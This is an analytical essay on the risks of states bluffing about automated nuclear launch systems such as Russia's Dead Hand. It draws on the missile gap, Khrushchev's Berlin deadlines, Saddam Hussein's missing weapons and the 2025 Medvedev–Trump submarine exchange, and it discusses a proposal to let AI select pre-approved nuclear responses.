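They argued that the time to respond to an attack was shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. They feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, could leave a president with six minutes at most. They therefore proposed that the president choose responses in advance and that an artificial intelligence detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces. They pointed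 out that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess the attack itself.

Lowther and McGiffin also set out three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or station weapons close enough to its rivals to put them under the same time pressure. They wrote that they were not primarily concerned with which option the country chose. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nevertheless described their solution as giving artificial intelligence "control over the launch button".

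Lowther and McGiffin's article cites Perimeter mainly as a precedent, and its case for an American system would be much the same without it. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that claims of automation spread from one country to another. Russia's premature publicity for its Poseidon torpedo also supported the argument for automating launches, and may have mattered more. The article listed Poseidon among the weapons that could defeat the American command system before it responded, six years before Russia announced that a submarine had launched one under reactor power.

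O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that they had exaggerated the threat. Over long distances, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. Poseidon cannot reach the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska because it is too far inland. O'Brien also doubted that a computer could handle the false and missing data of a real war. He preferred simpler precautions, such as mobile command posts, sealed instructions aboard submarines and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight.

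The United States did not publicly adopt the proposal, and three years later it promised to keep a human in the loop. A possible reason, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is that states confident they could strike back after an attack seem less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. If so, a country with a small or vulnerable arsenal is more likely than the United States to respond to a rival's fictitious system by building a real one.

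### Khrushchev's missiles and the American build-up

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bluffed about the size of his country's missile force. In August 1957, he announced missiles that could reach "any part of the globe," according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. In November 1958, Moscow claimed to have begun serial production. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile, but it did not have the large force that these claims implied. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), a study for the RAND Corporation, described the claims as an attempt to deceive the West.

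American estimates of the Soviet force were far too high. The figures below come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental force | When |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | Possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Expected by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | At the time |

Even the last figure was somewhat high, and the agency later lowered it. Air Force intelligence disagreed at the time and thought there were about 50 launchers.

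The bluff was only one cause of these errors. The agency's history also attributes them to the launch of Sputnik, earlier Soviet progress with shorter-range missiles, and cuts to the Soviet bomber programme that seemed to free resources for missiles. American intelligence could not observe most of the Soviet Union, and its analysts decided that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. But they did pay attention to Khrushchev. A CIA paper (1960) reviewed his statements on war since 1957 and found him increasingly confident about the balance of forces.

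The American build-up also continued after the bluff had failed. The September 1961 estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". That month, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended buying another 150 Minuteman missiles and six Polaris submarines. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines.

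President Kennedy had good reason to doubt the missile gap in February 1961 but could not have been certain. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy already knew that month that there was no gap. If so, the Soviet bluff can hardly have caused his decisions. But six days after the news conference that Reeves describes, Sherman Kent of the CIA dictated a briefing note admitting that nobody knew precisely how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The bluff probably helped to create the political demand for more missiles, which continued after the bluff ended.

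A false claim of automation would be less likely to cause such a build-up. Buying more missiles is a natural response to an enemy who seems to have more, but it does little to counter an automatic trigger. In the first British survey by Schwartz and Horowitz, automating the threat did not make the public significantly more willing to spend on defence.

A false claim of automation might become more harmful over time, though. American intelligence discovered the truth about the Soviet missiles within four years because satellites could photograph their launch sites. Photographs cannot show whether a sensor is connected to a launch circuit, so another government could go on preparing for a fictitious machine for decades.

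### When someone calls the bluff

An adversary who doubts the claim may cross the line that supposedly triggers a launch. When nothing happens, the bluffer has to accept the humiliation or respond in some other way. Khrushchev twice backed down over Berlin. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave the western part of the city, then let the deadline pass. He set another for the end of 1961 and dropped it that October.

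Days later, Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was far stronger. The Soviet defence minister accused the Americans of preparing a surprise nuclear attack. A government caught bluffing may well fear that its enemy will take advantage of its weakness. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a secret meeting in July 1961 and interpreted it as showing that officials had presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. That interpretation is open to doubt, because the committee behind the presentation normally studied Soviet attacks on the United States.

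In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and their discovery brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. A CIA study lists both the deceptive missile claims and the Cuban deployment among the Soviet Union's substitutes for a crash programme to build intercontinental missiles. If that is right, Khrushchev deployed the missiles after his false claims had stopped working. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so the failed bluff was probably only one of his reasons.

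A state caught bluffing about automation could make its claim true much more easily than Khrushchev could. He needed missiles, ships and a willing ally, but a government that already has sensors, command rockets and a working bunker may need only to connect them. It would then have a real automatic system, with all the risk of accidents that the bluff had avoided, at a time when it was humiliated and expected another challenge. Its generals might still refuse, as Marshal Akhromeev reportedly did.

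A leader who bluffs about an automatic system can also back down more easily than Khrushchev could, because he can claim that the machine was on and that he stopped it in time. Johnson suggests that backing down may hurt a leader less when the danger seems to come from something outside his control. A leader seems very unlikely to order a nuclear launch just to hide that there was no machine. He is more likely to raise the alert level of his forces or stage a nuclear test, either of which would still be dangerous.

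### Saddam Hussein's missing weapons

Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq partly because his enemies believed he had weapons that he did not have. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining stocks that summer, without inspectors present, and later could not prove it. In October 2002, American intelligence estimated that Iraq probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq declared in December that it had no banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

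Saddam told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. He never publicly claimed to have weapons of mass destruction, although this account makes it sound as if he was bluffing Iran. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's behaviour came more from fear of admitting past cheating, and from officials failing to carry out orders, than from a plan to deter anyone. Whatever his motive, he could not keep Iran uncertain about his weapons while convincing the United States that he had disarmed.

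A state that bluffs about automation has the same difficulty with several audiences as Iraq had, but it would be in much less danger of invasion. The Americans believed that Iraq did not yet have nuclear weapons, whereas an enemy who believed in a fictitious Russian trigger would still face Russia's real missiles. Iraq was also legally obliged to disarm, but no treaty forbids a state from automating its launch orders.

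Iraq is more useful as a warning that a bluff can mislead a state's own officers. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told American investigators that Saddam surprised his generals in December 2002 by informing them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. His earlier boasting had led many of them to expect a hidden reserve, and morale fell quickly.

Officers who believed in a fictitious automatic launch system could make worse mistakes. If a submarine captain lost contact with Moscow and assumed that the machine had already launched everything else, he might see little point in waiting. A reserve crew that trusted the machine might be slow to repair the link that people would use to send the order. Even a new president might not be told that the system was fictitious, and could take risks that his predecessor would have avoided. A state could prevent this by telling its officers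 the truth, but each person it told could leak it. There is no known case of such a mistake involving nuclear automation, although Russian officers can also read exaggerated newspaper articles about it.

### Medvedev's "Dead Hand" and Trump's submarines

The clearest recent example of a leader responding to talk of the Dead Hand began as an argument about Ukraine. Bourke's *Donald Trump threatens nuclear escalation, orders subs moved after Dmitry Medvedev warning* traces it to a social media post of 28 July 2025, in which Medvedev mocked Trump for shortening Russia's deadline to agree to a ceasefire. The Wire, an Indian news site, quotes Medvedev as calling each new ultimatum "a step towards war". Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July, Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be.

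The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two "nuclear submarines" to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. Stewart, Landay and Jones of Reuters reported that the Navy and the Pentagon would not comment on whether any submarine had moved. Trump was vaguer in September, when he told senior officers that he had moved "a submarine or two" to the coast of Russia, according to the official transcript of his *Remarks to the Department of War in Quantico, Virginia* (2025).

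Analysts disagreed about what kind of submarine Trump meant. CSIS, a Washington research institute, concluded in *Trump Moves “Nuclear” Subs* that they were almost certainly attack submarines, which run on nuclear power but carry no nuclear weapons. Trident missiles can reach Russia from anywhere in the Atlantic, so moving the submarines that carry them would have served little purpose. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thought that Trump probably meant missile submarines and that the order had slightly improved their readiness. He regarded the announcement as a careful and useful warning to Russia. CSIS has the better argument about the type of submarine, but neither source could confirm that any had moved.

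Few observers saw a serious risk of war. Stewart and colleagues quote Evelyn Farkas, a former Pentagon official, who called the episode signalling. They also quote Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who warned of a "commitment trap" if people came to expect Trump to act on such words. *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025) reports that Putin's spokesman asked everyone to be very careful with nuclear rhetoric and noted that American submarines were always on alert. Trump and Putin met in Alaska less than two weeks later.

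The exchange is poor evidence about automation. Medvedev did not say that missiles would launch by themselves, and Trump told the officers at Quantico that he had acted because someone had used the word "nuclear". An ordinary nuclear threat might have produced the same post. The exchange does show that a remark about the Dead Hand can draw a public military response from a president. Trump responded this way although some of his officials had told Reuters beforehand that they saw no serious threat behind the remark.

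Their reaction also suggests that bluffing could do harm more slowly, by teaching officials to ignore real warnings. Medvedev has kept making threats, writing in November 2026 that Russia sometimes has an "obligation" to use nuclear weapons, according to *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026). If Russia one day switched on a real automatic system and sent Medvedev to warn the West, officials who had spent years ignoring him might ignore that too. They would be more likely to believe a warning sent through a private military channel, provided that nobody had used the channel to bluff.

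### Belief, doubt and exposure

Saddam suffered because the Americans believed he had the weapons, but the worst crisis connected with Khrushchev's claims came after the Americans had stopped believing them. For a nuclear-armed state that claims automatic launch, being believed is probably less dangerous than being disbelieved. An adversary who believes the claim may add targets, spend more or consider a similar system, but these responses are slow, and the state's real missiles would provoke much of the spending anyway. The main exception is when the state announces a time for switching on the machine, because an adversary who believes the announcement may act before then.

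Doubt about the claim is usually harmless, because an adversary who ignores it behaves much as if nobody had made it. Doubt becomes dangerous when the bluffer thinks the adversary is convinced. Suppose Russia believes that NATO sees a 50 percent risk of a nuclear launch if it defends Estonia, but NATO suspects the system has a secret off switch and puts the risk at 7 percent. Russia might invade, expecting NATO to stay out, and end up at war with it. The bluff would have caused that war if Russia would not have invaded without it. Johnson notes that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, which makes this mistake more likely.

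Exposure should be rare, because only a spy, a defector or someone crossing the line that supposedly triggers the system is likely to reveal the lie. But exposure could also do the most harm, because the bluffer could respond by building the system it had claimed to have. A government that discovered the bluff might therefore do better to ignore the threat and keep quiet about what it knew, though it would then struggle to explain to frightened voters and allies why it was not afraid.
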